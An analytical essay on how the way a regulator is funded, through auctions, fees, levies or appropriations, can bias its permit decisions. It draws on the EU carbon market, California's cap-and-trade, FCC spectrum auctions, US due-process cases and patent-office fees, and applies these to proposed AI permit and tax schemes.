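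*EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the EU's carbon permit auctions raised €38.8 billion in 2024 and have raised more than €250 billion in total. Most of this goes to national governments, which must spend it on climate and energy. The law separates the seller of the permits from the decision on how many to issue, but the governments that spend the revenue still vote on the cap in the Council.

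### The reserve for surplus allowances

Companies can keep unused allowances for later years, and a large surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2019, the Market Stability Reserve has adjusted auction volumes by formula. Each year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation. If there are more than 1,096 million, the reserve withholds 24 percent of the total from upcoming auctions. If there are between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds the excess over 833 million. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million.

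The EU carbon market's reserve will take in about 190.5 million allowances from September 2026 to August 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*. That implies about 1,023 million allowances in circulation under the reserve's intake formula.

The reserve can also permanently reduce the total number of allowances. The EU cancels any allowances in it above 400 million, and had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026). That is more than two years' worth of allowances at the 2024 cap.

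### Selling early to raise €20 billion

In May 2022, the Commission proposed selling allowances from the reserve to raise €20 billion for REPowerEU, its plan to end the EU's dependence on Russian fossil fuels. Many of those allowances were due for cancellation, so selling them would have let companies emit more in total. In October, the Parliament's environment committee voted instead to bring forward auctions planned for 2027 to 2030, partly to avoid using the reserve, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Peter Liese’s draft opinion on financing ‘REPowerEU’ from ETS revenues*.

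The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/435* (2023), was a compromise, described in its text as an "extraordinary and one-time measure". It raised €8 billion from allowances that national governments would otherwise have sold between 2027 and 2030, and €12 billion from allowances belonging to the Innovation Fund, which supports new low-carbon technology. Sales had to stop when they reached these sums, or on 31 August 2026 at the latest.

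The sales began in July 2023. The governments' part reached €8 billion on 22 June 2026, after the sale of 111,455,000 allowances, according to the European Commission's *Suspension of auctioning of Member States Recovery and Resilience Facility allowances* (2026). The average price was about €72. EEX's *Revised calendar for 2026 EUA auctions* (2026) gives 13 July as the end date for the Innovation Fund's part. If the Fund's allowances sold for the same average price, the two parts totalled roughly 280 million allowances, about a fifth of the cap for 2024.

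These additions to supply were large. In early June 2026, each auction on the common platform offered 3,198,500 allowances, about 30 percent of them for REPowerEU. EEX's *Primary Auction Calendar* (2026) shows the volume falling to 2,246,500 once both parts had ended.

### A target in euros

Because the law fixed the amount of money to be raised and not the number of allowances, a lower price meant selling more of them. Raising €20 billion takes 250 million allowances at an average price of €80 and 333 million at €60, and the extra supply could push the price down further.

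The Commission had to keep adjusting the number of allowances it sold. In July 2025 it changed planned REPowerEU sales for 2026 to 93.28 million allowances, based partly on the money already raised and recent prices (European Commission, *Revised 2025 and 2026 EU ETS auction calendars published*, 2025). Higher prices then brought in the money sooner. In June 2026, Carbon Pulse's *EEX will stop REPowerEU carbon auctions once €20 bln target is hit* (2026) reported that stopping at the target could mean selling about 20 million fewer allowances that year than scheduled. If prices had fallen, more allowances would have been needed to reach the target.

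The early sales probably held prices down somewhat. FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises* (2025) reports that analysts at Commerzbank, a German bank, attributed most of a 3 percent rise in the surplus in 2024 to the early sales and thought they were slowing the recovery in prices. The price still rose by about €10 between early April and late May 2025, to around €70, and nobody can observe what it would have been without the early sales.

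### Did the sale break the cap?

Most of the sale only brought forward allowances that would have been auctioned later. National governments will therefore have about 111 million fewer to auction between 2027 and 2030, or roughly 28 million a year. The Innovation Fund's allowances also came from within the existing cap.

The exception was 27 million allowances that the law took from the reserve to replenish the Innovation Fund. Earlier caps already included these allowances, so using them didn't breach the legal limit. But the EU would otherwise have cancelled them, so companies could emit up to 27 million tonnes more than under the old rules, about a tenth of the amount sold early.

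The reserve may offset some of this. Suppose the EU sells 100 allowances early and companies save all of them. While the surplus is above 1,096 million, the reserve removes 24 from the next year's auctions, and if the reserve is already full, the EU cancels 24. Total emissions could then be lower than without the early sale. But if cheaper allowances encourage companies to emit more immediately, the surplus grows less and the reserve removes fewer. Selling early could therefore raise or lower total emissions.

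Keeping the volume decision separate from the seller worked well. EEX cut the next day's auction after the first target was reached, although buyers would presumably have taken more. The pressure to raise money influenced the legislators, who changed the schedule and saved some allowances from cancellation.

### Looser rules and the loss of revenue

In early 2026, EU carbon allowance prices fell by 29 percent in three months. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving*, from the EU's financial markets authority (ESMA), attributes the fall to differing expectations about future rules, energy costs and wider market conditions. If a fall of that size lasted a year and volumes stayed the same, it would cut auction revenue of the 2024 level by about €11 billion. European governments that wanted only auction revenue would therefore have had a reason to defend a tight cap that year.

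But in April the Commission proposed loosening the rules by no longer cancelling allowances in the reserve. In September the Parliament voted by 367 to 240 to keep cancellation but raise the threshold from 400 million to 650 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*. *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold* (Kefeli, 2026) reports that negotiators settled on 700 million on 20 October. If both institutions formally adopt the deal, the reserve will be able to hold 300 million more allowances, which could return to the market during a shortage.

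The Commission also proposed in July to slow the cap's yearly fall to 3.7 percent from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 percent from 2036 to 2040. European officials presented these changes largely as help for industry. Concern about costs probably explains them better than a wish for more auction revenue, although a government could still hope to earn more by selling more permits if it expected the price to fall only slightly.

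One part of the July proposal does tie the number of allowances to revenue. The EU would auction 250 million additional allowances between 2031 and 2040 and spend the proceeds on permanently removing the same number of tonnes of carbon dioxide (van Thuyne, 2026, *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System*). If the auctions didn't raise enough, it could sell another 10 million.

At €80 each, 260 million allowances would raise €20.8 billion, enough to pay about €83 per tonne for 250 million tonnes of removals. If removals cost more, the EU would have to find other money, buy fewer removals or issue more allowances. The first 250 million allowances wouldn't add to net emissions if the removals were real and lasting, but the EU would be issuing the other 10 million to cover a budget shortfall.

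Before the proposal came out, Energy Connects' *EU Designs €30 Billion Carbon Market Tool to Avoid Permit Deluge* also reported plans for a €30 billion investment tool, funded by allowances from a reserve for new companies and a buffer of free permits. Three years after the "one-time" REPowerEU measure, European officials were again planning to pay for public spending with allowances.

### California and the case for selling fewer

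A regulator that auctions permits can also raise more money by selling fewer of them, and California offers a test of this case. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) both decides how many allowances to issue and runs the quarterly auctions, two jobs that the EU separates. The legislature sets the state's emissions targets and decides how to spend the state's share of the proceeds, which has helped pay for a high-speed railway. Utilities also receive allowances and pass their value on to customers as bill credits, which have totaled $16 billion so far, according to CARB.

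In January 2026, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) proposed removing a third of the allowances it planned to sell through 2045. According to *California proposes slashing greenhouse gas permit supply* (von Kaenel and Mulkern, 2026), some environmental groups wanted it to remove more before 2030, both to cut emissions and to raise money. CARB had previously considered a 48 percent emissions cut by 2030 but settled on 40 percent because of costs, staff said.

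CARB estimated that even its more moderate plan would bring utilities a net $9.7 billion more, assuming an allowance price of $68 a tonne. But a comment in CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response* objected that the price had historically stayed close to the legal minimum. If it stayed there after CARB reduced the supply of allowances, sales would bring in less money.

The latest auction before the decision gave some support to that objection. *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote* (von Kaenel, 2026) reports that the auction sold out and raised $770 million, but the price was less than $1 above the minimum. Buyers already knew that a reduction was likely, so they should have been willing to pay more if they had expected a severe shortage.

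The board approved the changes by nine votes to four on 29 May, according to Argus Media's *CARB adopts cap‑and‑invest changes* (2026). The final rule removes 118 million allowances and reduces the cap by 11 percent a year for the rest of the decade, then by an average of 7 percent a year until 2045, according to CARB. The rule also offers manufacturers free allowances if they invest in cutting their emissions. St. John reports that critics worry this could undermine the state's climate goals. Free allowances bring in no auction revenue, so a regulator focused on money would have little reason to offer them.

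In California, CARB rejected a tighter cap that some of the cap's supporters expected to raise more money. This is evidence that an agency that sets the number of permits and sells them won't always choose the number that earns the most. But it is a weak test of what CARB would do if it could keep the proceeds, because CARB doesn't control how the state spends them and nobody knew whether the tighter cap would have earned more.

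ESMA found that the EU sold slightly fewer carbon allowances in 2025, while the average price rose by 13 percent and auction revenue by 11 percent. This is consistent with scarcity raising revenue, but prices could have risen for many reasons besides the small drop in supply.

### The bar on considering spectrum revenue

A radio licence usually gives a company the right to use certain frequencies in a particular area. Before 1993, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) awarded licences by lottery or through hearings that compared applicants. Congress authorised auctions in its 1993 budget law and expected them to raise $10.2 billion over five years. In the same law, it told the FCC not to base certain decisions on auction revenue.

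Section 309(j)(7) of title 47 of the US Code, which appears in govinfo's *Application for license*, limits how the FCC may use expected auction revenue in its decisions. The stricter of its two parts applies when the FCC decides what a band of frequencies is for, or sets the area and bandwidth that each licence covers. The FCC must decide whether such a choice serves the public interest, and it may not base that finding on expected auction revenue.

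The weaker part applies to payment rules, such as whether winners pay all at once or in instalments. The FCC may consider revenue when it sets these rules, but it can't base its finding "solely or predominantly" on it. The law also lets the FCC continue to consider consumer demand, which leaves room for argument because the frequencies consumers want also attract high bids.

A court case showed how much the rule leaves out. In the late 1980s, Ranger Cellular and Miller Communications applied for rural mobile phone licences, which the FCC awarded by lottery at the time. Congress ended those lotteries in 1997, before the FCC had settled who would get six of the licences. The FCC decided to auction them and let new companies bid, because otherwise only three bidders would have been eligible. Ranger sued, arguing among other things that the FCC had opened the auction to raise more money.

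Ranger lost the case. In *Ranger Cellular and Miller Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Chief Judge Ginsburg (2003) wrote that the part of the rule Ranger relied on covered only payment methods, so that part did not stop the FCC from considering revenue when it decided who could bid. The FCC hadn't noticed this until the lawsuit. In its original order, it had tried to show that it was complying with the rule, and said its aims were competition and faster service in rural areas.

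Even where the rule applies, a violation would be hard to prove. The FCC argued that the highest bidder would be strongly motivated to put the frequencies to good use quickly. If that is right, an official who wants revenue and one who wants good phone service will often make the same choice and can give the same public reasons for it. The argument is weaker for dangerous activities, because a high bid shows how much a company expects to earn, not how safe its project is.

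### What Congress can still do

The rule restricts the FCC, but Congress can still order an auction to raise money. In 1996, Congress told the FCC to begin auctioning a set of frequencies by April 1997 and counted on about $1.8 billion from the sale. Bidders paid less than $14 million in total, and some licences sold for $1. A regulator free to choose the date might have waited until companies had equipment and plans for those frequencies.

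Congress has also made some sales conditional on revenue. Under a 2004 law, the FCC can't complete an auction of certain frequencies used by federal agencies unless the bids cover at least 110 percent of the expected cost of moving those agencies to other frequencies. This protects taxpayers, who would otherwise have to pay the difference. In 2012, Congress went further and committed future auction money to specific uses, including $7 billion for an emergency services communications network and $20.4 billion for deficit reduction.

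The FCC's general authority to hold auctions expired in March 2023. In July 2025, Congress restored it until 30 September 2034, with exceptions for some frequencies, according to Counsel Stack's *Special Provisions Relating to Radio*. Congress also told the government to find 800 megahertz of spectrum to auction. The law requires an amount of spectrum rather than a sum of money, but it was a budget law, and legislators counted on roughly $85 billion from the auctions over ten years to help pay for it.

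The revenue bar was still in force, but it couldn't prevent this, because an ordinary law doesn't stop Congress from passing another one. Once Congress has ordered a sale, the FCC doesn't need to justify it by the expected revenue. An AI law that barred the licensing agency from considering permit revenue could likewise protect the agency's own decisions, but a later legislature that needed money could still order the agency to sell more permits.

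An order from Congress to auction spectrum can restrict safety decisions too. In 2021, an FCC auction of frequencies for mobile phone networks drew about $81 billion in bids. The FCC had left a 220-megahertz gap between these frequencies and those that aircraft use to measure their height above the ground, and considered that wide enough. The FAA feared interference and restricted some landings, and phone companies agreed to limit their new service near airports in January 2022. There is no good evidence that revenue influenced the FCC's judgement. But in 2025, Congress told the FCC to auction at least 100 megahertz from within that gap by July 2027. The FCC can still set limits on power and location to protect aircraft, but it can no longer leave the whole gap empty.

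## Laws and budget rules that keep revenue out of decisions

Congress told the FCC not to base certain decisions on expected auction revenue, but a rule about officials' reasons is hard to enforce. US courts apply a more practical rule to judges and some other officials. They look at how the official is paid and don't require proof that the money changed a decision.

### Judges who gained from their verdicts

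During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people for alcohol offences without a jury. The mayor of North College Hill received fees only when he convicted a defendant, and he had made $696.35 this way on top of his salary. The village kept part of the fines and used the money to hire lawyers and detectives, who could arrest people anywhere in the county. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction under this system. It held that a judge with a direct and substantial financial interest in convicting can't give a fair trial. It also set a broader test of whether the arrangement offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to treat the accused unfairly.

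The closest legal parallel to an issuance fee is in *Connally v. Georgia* (1977). A Georgia justice of the peace had no salary and received $5 for each search warrant he issued, but nothing if he refused one. The U.S. Supreme Court found the system unconstitutional even though the fee was small. The parallel isn't exact, because the justice of the peace kept the fee himself and a permit reviewer doesn't.

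In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court had already extended the rule to money that goes to an institution. The mayor of Monroeville, Ohio, had fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offences. He took no share of the fines, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and his court supplied 37 to 51 percent of village revenue each year from 1964 to 1968. When a new state law threatened that income, the village hired a management consultant. Its police chief preferred to charge people under village ordinances because fines for state offences went to the county.

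The village argued that the driver could get a new trial in another court. The Court replied that he was entitled to an impartial judge the first time, and that the chance of a reversal wouldn't reduce the mayor's incentive to convict. It distinguished an earlier case in Xenia, Ohio, where the mayor was one of five commissioners and had little control over the city's money. The two dissenters in *Ward* thought the majority was assuming that mayors would often break their oaths, and they preferred to look for bias case by case.

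In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found the link between an agency's revenue and its officials' decisions too weak to support a claim of bias. The Labor Department's Employment Standards Administration had fined Jerrico, a restaurant company, $103,000 for child labour violations, and the law let the agency use such fines to cover its enforcement costs. Jerrico argued that this encouraged officials to impose too many fines. The Court disagreed because the official who set the fine acted more like a prosecutor than a judge, and the company could get a fresh hearing before a judge whose office received none of the money. That judge had cut Jerrico's fine to $18,500. The official's salary was fixed, and a national office decided who got the proceeds. Child labour fines never exceeded 0.7 percent of the agency's appropriation between 1976 and 1978, and each year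 the agency returned more unspent money to the Treasury than it collected in these fines.

A more recent case concerned the patent office, whose Patent Trial and Appeal Board decides whether to review challenged patents. Reviews bring the office more fees, and Mobility Workx, a patent owner, argued that this gave the board's judges a reason to open them. The federal appeals court for patents rejected the argument in 2021. Schwabe's *Mobility Workx, LLC v. Unified Patents, LLC*, a law firm's summary, reports the court's view that Congress's control of the office's budget made any interest in fees "too tenuous" to violate the Constitution. The judges also earned credit for the decisions they wrote, but IPWatchdog's *CAFC Shoots Down Due Process Challenges to PTAB Structure* (2021) quotes the court's answer that the credit didn't depend on the outcome. This answers only part of the complaint,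 because opening a review still gives the judges another decision to earn credit for. Judge Pauline Newman dissented from what she called an "endorsement of the status quo".

### Would a permit agency fail the test?

The imaginary AI agency funded entirely by issuance fees seems to have a worse conflict of interest than Monroeville did, because all of its income depends on favourable decisions, while the village depended on convictions for about half of its income at most. Deciding whether an applicant meets a safety standard is also closer to judging than to prosecuting. A director who both approves licences and has to balance the budget is in much the same position as the mayor.

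The agency would probably satisfy due process if people with no responsibility for its finances made the licensing decisions, as in Xenia, or if Congress decided each year how much of the fee income the agency could spend, which was enough in *Mobility Workx*.

Congressional control seems to be weak protection. One study found that the patent office came to favour lucrative applicants while Congress controlled its spending, especially once fee diversion had mostly stopped. The study covered the examiners who grant patents, not the board's judges. It therefore doesn't show that the court decided the case wrongly, but an arrangement that satisfies the Constitution can still influence decisions.

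A bigger problem with relying on the courts is that due process protects applicants from biased refusals much better than it protects the public from biased approvals. The Constitution protects people against losing life, liberty or property through an unfair process, but an issuance fee biases the process in the applicant's favour. A company that gets a licence won't complain, and a rejected company was refused in spite of the fee. The people with a grievance are those the licensed activity endangers, but they usually aren't parties to the decision and would struggle to show that it took anything from them in particular.

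The cases are more useful as a guide for legislators. Proving bias case by case, as the *Ward* dissenters wanted, would be nearly impossible when an official can read an ambiguous test result in the applicant's favour. The majority's approach lets a legislature judge a payment system before anyone has made a decision under it. The cases don't establish how much dependence is too much, though. Less than 1 percent of the budget was acceptable for a prosecutor, and 37 percent was too much for a judge.

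### What one refusal costs

Suppose an agency needs $100 million a year and normally grants 50 permits, each to a new firm, which brings the number of firms it regulates to 200. The table shows how refusing one of those permits would change the agency's income.

| How the agency gets $100 million | Income after one refusal | Cost of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Issuance fee of $2 million | $98 million | $2 million, once |
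| Levy of $500,000 on each firm | $99.5 million | $500,000 every year |
| Levy with the total fixed by law | $100 million | Nothing |
| Appropriation | $100 million | Nothing that year |

Under a levy at a fixed rate, the agency's loss from a refusal grows every year. After four years it equals the issuance fee the agency would have lost, and after ten years it reaches $5 million. If the law fixes the total instead, as it does for the NRC, the other 199 firms cover the loss by each paying about $2,500 more. To make a levy neutral, a legislature therefore has to fix the total the agency collects, not just the amount each firm pays.

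When a legislature funds an agency by appropriation, refusing a permit doesn't reduce the agency's funding that year because the legislature has already voted the money. But if legislators set the next budget by allowing $2 million for each permit issued, the refusal costs the agency $2 million a year later.

### Five budget rules

Each of these rules removes some of the pressure to approve, and each has a price.

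| Rule | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay receipts into the treasury | The agency's gain from issuing a permit | The government's wish to sell more permits | The agency needs another source of money |
| Fixed appropriation | Any link between this year's permits and this year's budget | The need to please legislators before the next vote | Legislators can starve the agency |
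| Multi-year funding with a reserve | The need to approve more when money is short | The wish for extra money, if approvals still bring it in | Legislators have less control |
| Levy with a fixed total | The gain from licensing one more firm | The need to keep large payers content | Existing firms pay for reviewing newcomers |
| Full-cost application fee | The gain from approving instead of refusing | The wish for more applications, including repeat ones | Small applicants may not be able to afford it |

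The Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849 requires officials to turn over the money they receive to the Treasury without first deducting their costs. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids agencies to commit more money than Congress has appropriated. An agency subject to both can't spend the proceeds of an extra permit. But DeMuth and Greve argue that Congress has made so many exceptions that the general rule no longer describes how agencies are run.

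A revenue forecast can become a target. In 1990 the US Attorney General urged federal prosecutors to seize more property in the last three months of the fiscal year. The Justice Department had projected $470 million from seizures, and he warned that missing the figure would undermine confidence in its budget projections. The department could keep that money, so its incentive was stronger than that of an agency that pays everything into the treasury. But a treasury also forecasts permit income, and the head of such an agency may not want to cause a shortfall.

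Appropriations work best when they replace fees completely. If an agency receives both, legislators can cut the appropriation as the fees grow, a possibility the Supreme Court mentioned in *Marshall*. DeMuth and Greve cite research on American police forces that could keep some of the property they seized. Budget authorities reduced police funding in response, and the police then seized more. A permit agency in that position would have to keep issuing permits to maintain its budget.

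In the approval rule from the theory, treasury deposits, fixed-total levies and application fees all reduce f, the extra money an agency gets from approving a permit. A reserve instead reduces λ, the weight officials give to money, because an agency with savings needs the next fee less. It should therefore help a well-meaning agency in a bad year but do little to restrain one that always wants a bigger budget.

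The size of the reserve matters too. In fiscal year 2016 the patent office collected about $200 million less than Congress had authorised it to spend. It covered about three-quarters of the gap by drawing $148.2 million from a reserve of earlier surplus fees. Congress has to approve spending from that reserve.

Who pays a levy also matters. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the firms that audit listed companies, gets very little of its money from those firms. For 2015 it charged listed companies and securities brokers $226.6 million, while the audit firms paid about $1.6 million in annual fees, according to DeMuth and Greve. Losing an audit firm would hardly affect the board's budget. The central pool in Gujarat's trial removed the same financial link between an inspector and the firm inspected. But DeMuth and Greve regard the board's charge as a tax, and Congress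 doesn't vote on its amount.

### Charging for the review instead of the permit

In *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) turned their findings into a plan for the patent office. In fiscal year 2016, the office charged a large company $1,600 for an examination, which cost about $4,200 on average. The office collected $274 million in issuance fees and $1,214 million in renewal fees.

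One proposal would raise the examination fee to the full cost of examination and abolish the issuance fee. If applications suddenly increased, their fees would pay for more examiners, and if more of them deserved refusal, the office could refuse them without running short of money.

The proposal would keep renewal fees because they lead owners to drop patents they don't think are worth the fee, and anyone can then use those inventions. But the money would go into a separate fund that the patent office couldn't spend on its operations. The fund would give rebates to small applicants, who would otherwise lose their discount. The poorest group of applicants paid $400 for an examination in 2016 and would owe about $4,200 before any rebate.

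Of these changes, separating the renewal money probably matters most, because renewal fees brought in more than four times as much as issuance fees. It is also the hardest to achieve, because only Congress can create the separate fund, while the office can raise its fees for large companies and abolish the issuance fee on its own. If the office made only those two changes, it would still gain from granting patents that their owners were likely to renew. Even the full plan would leave a small incentive to grant patents, since more renewals would mean bigger rebates for the office's applicants.

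The main objection is that a higher fee would keep good inventions out. Frakes and Wasserman answer that lawyers cost far more than the fee, and that the European Patent Office charged about $5,000 for a comparable examination. They think even tripling the fee would not substantially reduce access. However, the research they cite found a negligible effect from small increases, which is weak evidence about the effect of a 160 percent increase. Small applicants would also face a new risk, because the rebate would shrink if their numbers grew faster than renewal income.

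The patent office hasn't adopted the plan, and its 2025 fee schedule still included an issuance fee. Parts of the plan would be easier for a safety agency, because its applicants are often large companies and a review fee is a small part of the cost of developing a reactor or a new drug. Full-cost pricing would be harder, since the cost of reviewing an unfamiliar technology is difficult to predict.

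### Starving a regulator

Funding an agency through appropriations removes its financial reward for approving permits, but gives legislators a way to pressure it. An industry that can't persuade the agency to be lenient can lobby a few members of a budget committee to cut the agency's staff, which attracts less attention than repealing a safety law. Legislators can also attach a rider, a clause that forbids the agency to spend money on a particular action, to block one decision without changing the rest of the budget.

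The threat of a budget cut can influence officials as much as a fee does. If refusing a powerful company raises the chance of a 20 percent cut to the agency's $100 million appropriation by ten percentage points, the expected cost of the refusal is 10 percent of $20 million, or $2 million, the same as under the issuance fee. The threat is also more selective than the fee, because it protects companies with allies in the legislature.

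An agency that charges users can still be underfunded if the legislature controls its spending. Before 2004, Congress diverted patent fees to other uses, so applicants were paying for examinations that the patent office couldn't afford to staff. The diversion is well documented, but Congress apparently wanted the money and didn't object to the office's decisions, so this isn't an example of an industry underfunding its regulator.

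There is better evidence on how reviewers decide when they have too little time. The patent office gives senior examiners fewer hours for each application, such as 23.4 in artificial intelligence, compared with 45.1 for a junior examiner. Frakes and Wasserman followed examiners through their promotions and found that their grant rates ended up 13 to 29 percent higher. Experience doesn't seem to explain this, since examiners became stricter the longer they stayed at one grade. The extra patents also did worse when the inventors applied in Europe and Japan, which suggests that many of them were mistakes. These examiners had less time because they were promoted, but a budget cut that reduced the time for each review could have a similar effect.

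That result depends on patent law's presumption that an application meets the standard, which means an examiner who hasn't found a reason to refuse it must grant the patent. Under a law that makes the applicant prove safety, an examiner who runs out of time can leave the application undecided. Underfunding the agency would then delay permits, so the industry would want the agency to have more money. Drug companies agreed to fees in 1992 for this reason. Underfunding is therefore most dangerous where a project may go ahead unless the agency objects in time. Even when the applicant must prove safety, legislators can respond to a long queue by imposing deadlines or exempting some projects altogether.

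Multi-year funding makes the threat of a budget cut less frequent, and a reserve gives an agency time to recover from one, but a determined legislature can still change the law.

### Agencies beyond the legislature's reach

Letting an agency raise and spend its own money could protect it from underfunding, but DeMuth and Greve object that this escapes the control of elected legislators. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and spend, and the annual budget is one of the main ways Congress directs agencies after creating them. Congress can cut a programme that has gone wrong, attach conditions to funding, or signal that it wants a change. An agency that writes binding rules and also funds itself has less reason to respond to Congress.

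DeMuth and Greve's main example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to regulate consumer lending. The bureau draws its budget, then about $500 million a year, from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit. They say that the party controlling both Congress and the presidency at the time wanted to protect the bureau from later opponents. This would make it harder for voters who elected those opponents to change what the bureau did. The objection is especially strong for an agency that decides whether a whole industry may grow, because people disagree about that question and may change their minds.

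Congress can control an agency's spending even when the agency raises its own revenue. In 2016, licensing fees and a share of auction proceeds covered the Federal Communications Commission's operating budget of about $500 million, but Congress still decided each year how much the commission could spend. But the commission also ran a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, which collected about $8.8 billion a year from telecommunications companies without an annual vote. The commission adjusted the rate companies paid every quarter to match the fund's spending.

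DeMuth and Greve's argument has limits. Much of their evidence is about fines and legal settlements, which give an agency that keeps the money a reason to be too harsh, whereas keeping permit fees gives it a reason to be too lenient. They also suggest that Congress may sometimes let agencies raise money because it wants the proceeds, in which case the agency isn't independent of Congress. The Supreme Court has since rejected the constitutional challenges to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding in 2024 and to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone service, in 2025.

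Self-funding also protected the bureau less than both its supporters and its critics had expected. In February 2025 its new acting director, who wanted a much smaller agency, asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter. In July, Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half. A law that required a fixed payment each year, instead of leaving the request to the director, would have kept the director from turning down the money but would not have stopped Congress from cutting the limit.

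## AI permit proposals and laws, and who would be paid

Proposals for an AI permit agency usually describe its powers in far more detail than its income, but four proposals and one state law give a fair picture of the funding options.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article by Christoph from February 2026, proposes capping computing power for large training runs and auctioning permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes giving companies tradable allowances for running finished models. Sammet and Wale designed a tax on training for a hackathon about slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants the industry to fund a body that tests its most advanced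 models, including DeepMind's. New York has a law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which legislators rewrote in 2026 through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who pays | Who keeps the money | Who sets the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctioned compute permits | A winning bid | Developers | Unspecified, though some would pay for audits | The regulator, through a cap |
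| Free tradable allowances | Nothing at first | Companies that later buy spare allowances | Companies that sell them | A formula based on each company's own use |
| Tax on training | A training run above a threshold | Whoever trains the model | Social programmes, safety research or both | Developers, who decide how much to train at that price |
| Industry-funded testing body | Unspecified | Mostly the industry | The body | Nobody, though the body could coordinate a slowdown |
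| New York's AI office | The office's running costs | Large developers | The department that contains the office | Nobody |

### Auctioned permits with a risk rating

Under Christoph's plan, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the computing power available for them. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier for each developer. For the same run, a developer with strong safeguards might need 75 permits, while one with average safeguards would need 100.

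The multiplier could loosen the cap. If the regulator sells 30 permits and every developer has a multiplier of 1, developers can use 30 units of computing power in total. If evaluators then lower every multiplier to 0.75, the same 30 permits cover 40 units. The regulator could prevent this by selling fewer permits as ratings improve, but the article doesn't specify whether the regulator would.

Lenient safety ratings could also raise government revenue. In the earlier auction example, the price per unit was $100 million minus $1 million for each unit sold, so 30 units sold for $70 million each and raised $2.1 billion. With the lower multiplier, the same 30 permits let developers use 40 units, worth $60 million each. Each permit now covers a third more computing and sells for $80 million, so the auction raises $2.4 billion. Safety ratings would then affect both the volume of training and the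 government's income without any vote to change the cap.

Christoph suggests spending the auction proceeds on audits, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. That would keep the money away from the regulator if a separate body held it, but he doesn't say who would hold it. If the evaluators who set the multipliers were paid from the auctions, they would gain by being lenient whenever more computing meant more revenue.

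He also leaves open who would choose and pay the evaluators. If a developer planning a ten-unit run had its multiplier cut from 1 to 0.75, it would save 2.5 permits, worth $200 million at the price above, so it would have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. His suggestion that countries recognise one another's audits would make such an evaluator easier to find, unless the countries also agreed on how to assign auditors.

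### Free allowances and refundable deposits

Bornstein and Bedi would give allowances away because they fear that companies would move abroad to avoid buying them. A governing body would set each company's annual allowance A by the formula

A = O × B × C

O is how much computing the company does, B is a benchmark for the power each unit of computing should need, and C is an adjustment for that company. If B is 0.9 and C is 1, a company that does 1,000 units of computing gets 900 allowances and can sell any it doesn't need.

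The regulator earns nothing from this, so it has no revenue reason to issue more. But the total isn't fixed. If the company doubles its computing, its allowance rises to 1,800 once the records show the increase. The total would shrink only if the governing body lowered the benchmark faster than the industry grew.

The paper includes a proof that companies would do less computing under the scheme. In its model, a is the cost of a unit of computing, b is the market price of permission to do one, and k describes how quickly extra computing improves results. A company would choose

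(k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units without the scheme, and (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with it.

If k and a are both 1 and b is 0.44, computing falls from 1 unit to about 0.83. The proof covers a single year and treats the company's allowance as fixed. Under the paper's allocation formula, however, a company that computes more this year gets more free allowances later, and that incentive would offset some of the reduction.

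Companies would also have good reason to lobby a governing body that gives allowances away. Bornstein and Bedi would let the body adjust C to reward clean energy or penalise monopolistic behaviour, and raising C from 1 to 1.1 for the company in the example would give that company 90 more allowances to use or sell.

The scheme wouldn't do much to limit the development of new models. It is meant to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and it covers only the computing that answers users' requests. Bornstein and Bedi rejected a cap on all AI development as harsh and damaging to research.

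They briefly mention another idea that suits a safety agency better. A developer would pay a deposit before releasing a model and get it back with interest after a set period if the model caused no safety problems. They don't say who would hold the deposit or judge the model. If an agency could keep forfeited deposits, it would earn more by finding safety problems, the opposite of the bias an issuance fee creates. Paying forfeited deposits into the treasury would remove that incentive.

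### A tax that should raise less as it works

Sammet and Wale's tax would equal the size of a model multiplied by the amount of data used to train it and by a dollar rate. Their example is ChatGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 45 terabytes of text. If the rate were set so that the tax on training ChatGPT came to $1 billion, the tax would be about 200 times their estimate of the training cost. At that rate, the tax on a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 terabyte of data would be about $127,000. Models below a size threshold would be exempt.

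Nobody would approve individual runs under this plan, so the tax doesn't reward approvals. The danger is in how the government sets the rate. Suppose developers would do 40 large training runs a year without a tax, and every $100 million of tax per run deters two of them. A tax of $1 billion per run leaves 20 runs and raises $20 billion. A tax of $1.9 billion leaves two runs and raises $3.8 billion. A government that wanted revenue would choose the $1 billion tax, even though the $1.9 billion tax would stop most large runs.

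Sammet and Wale suggest spending the tax revenue on retraining, a basic income or AI safety research. Each would create a group that loses income if the tax succeeds, much as US states lose tobacco settlement money when people smoke less. Sammet and Wale also propose changing the rate frequently, possibly with oversight from an international body. Their plan doesn't separate the people who set the rate from those who spend the revenue.

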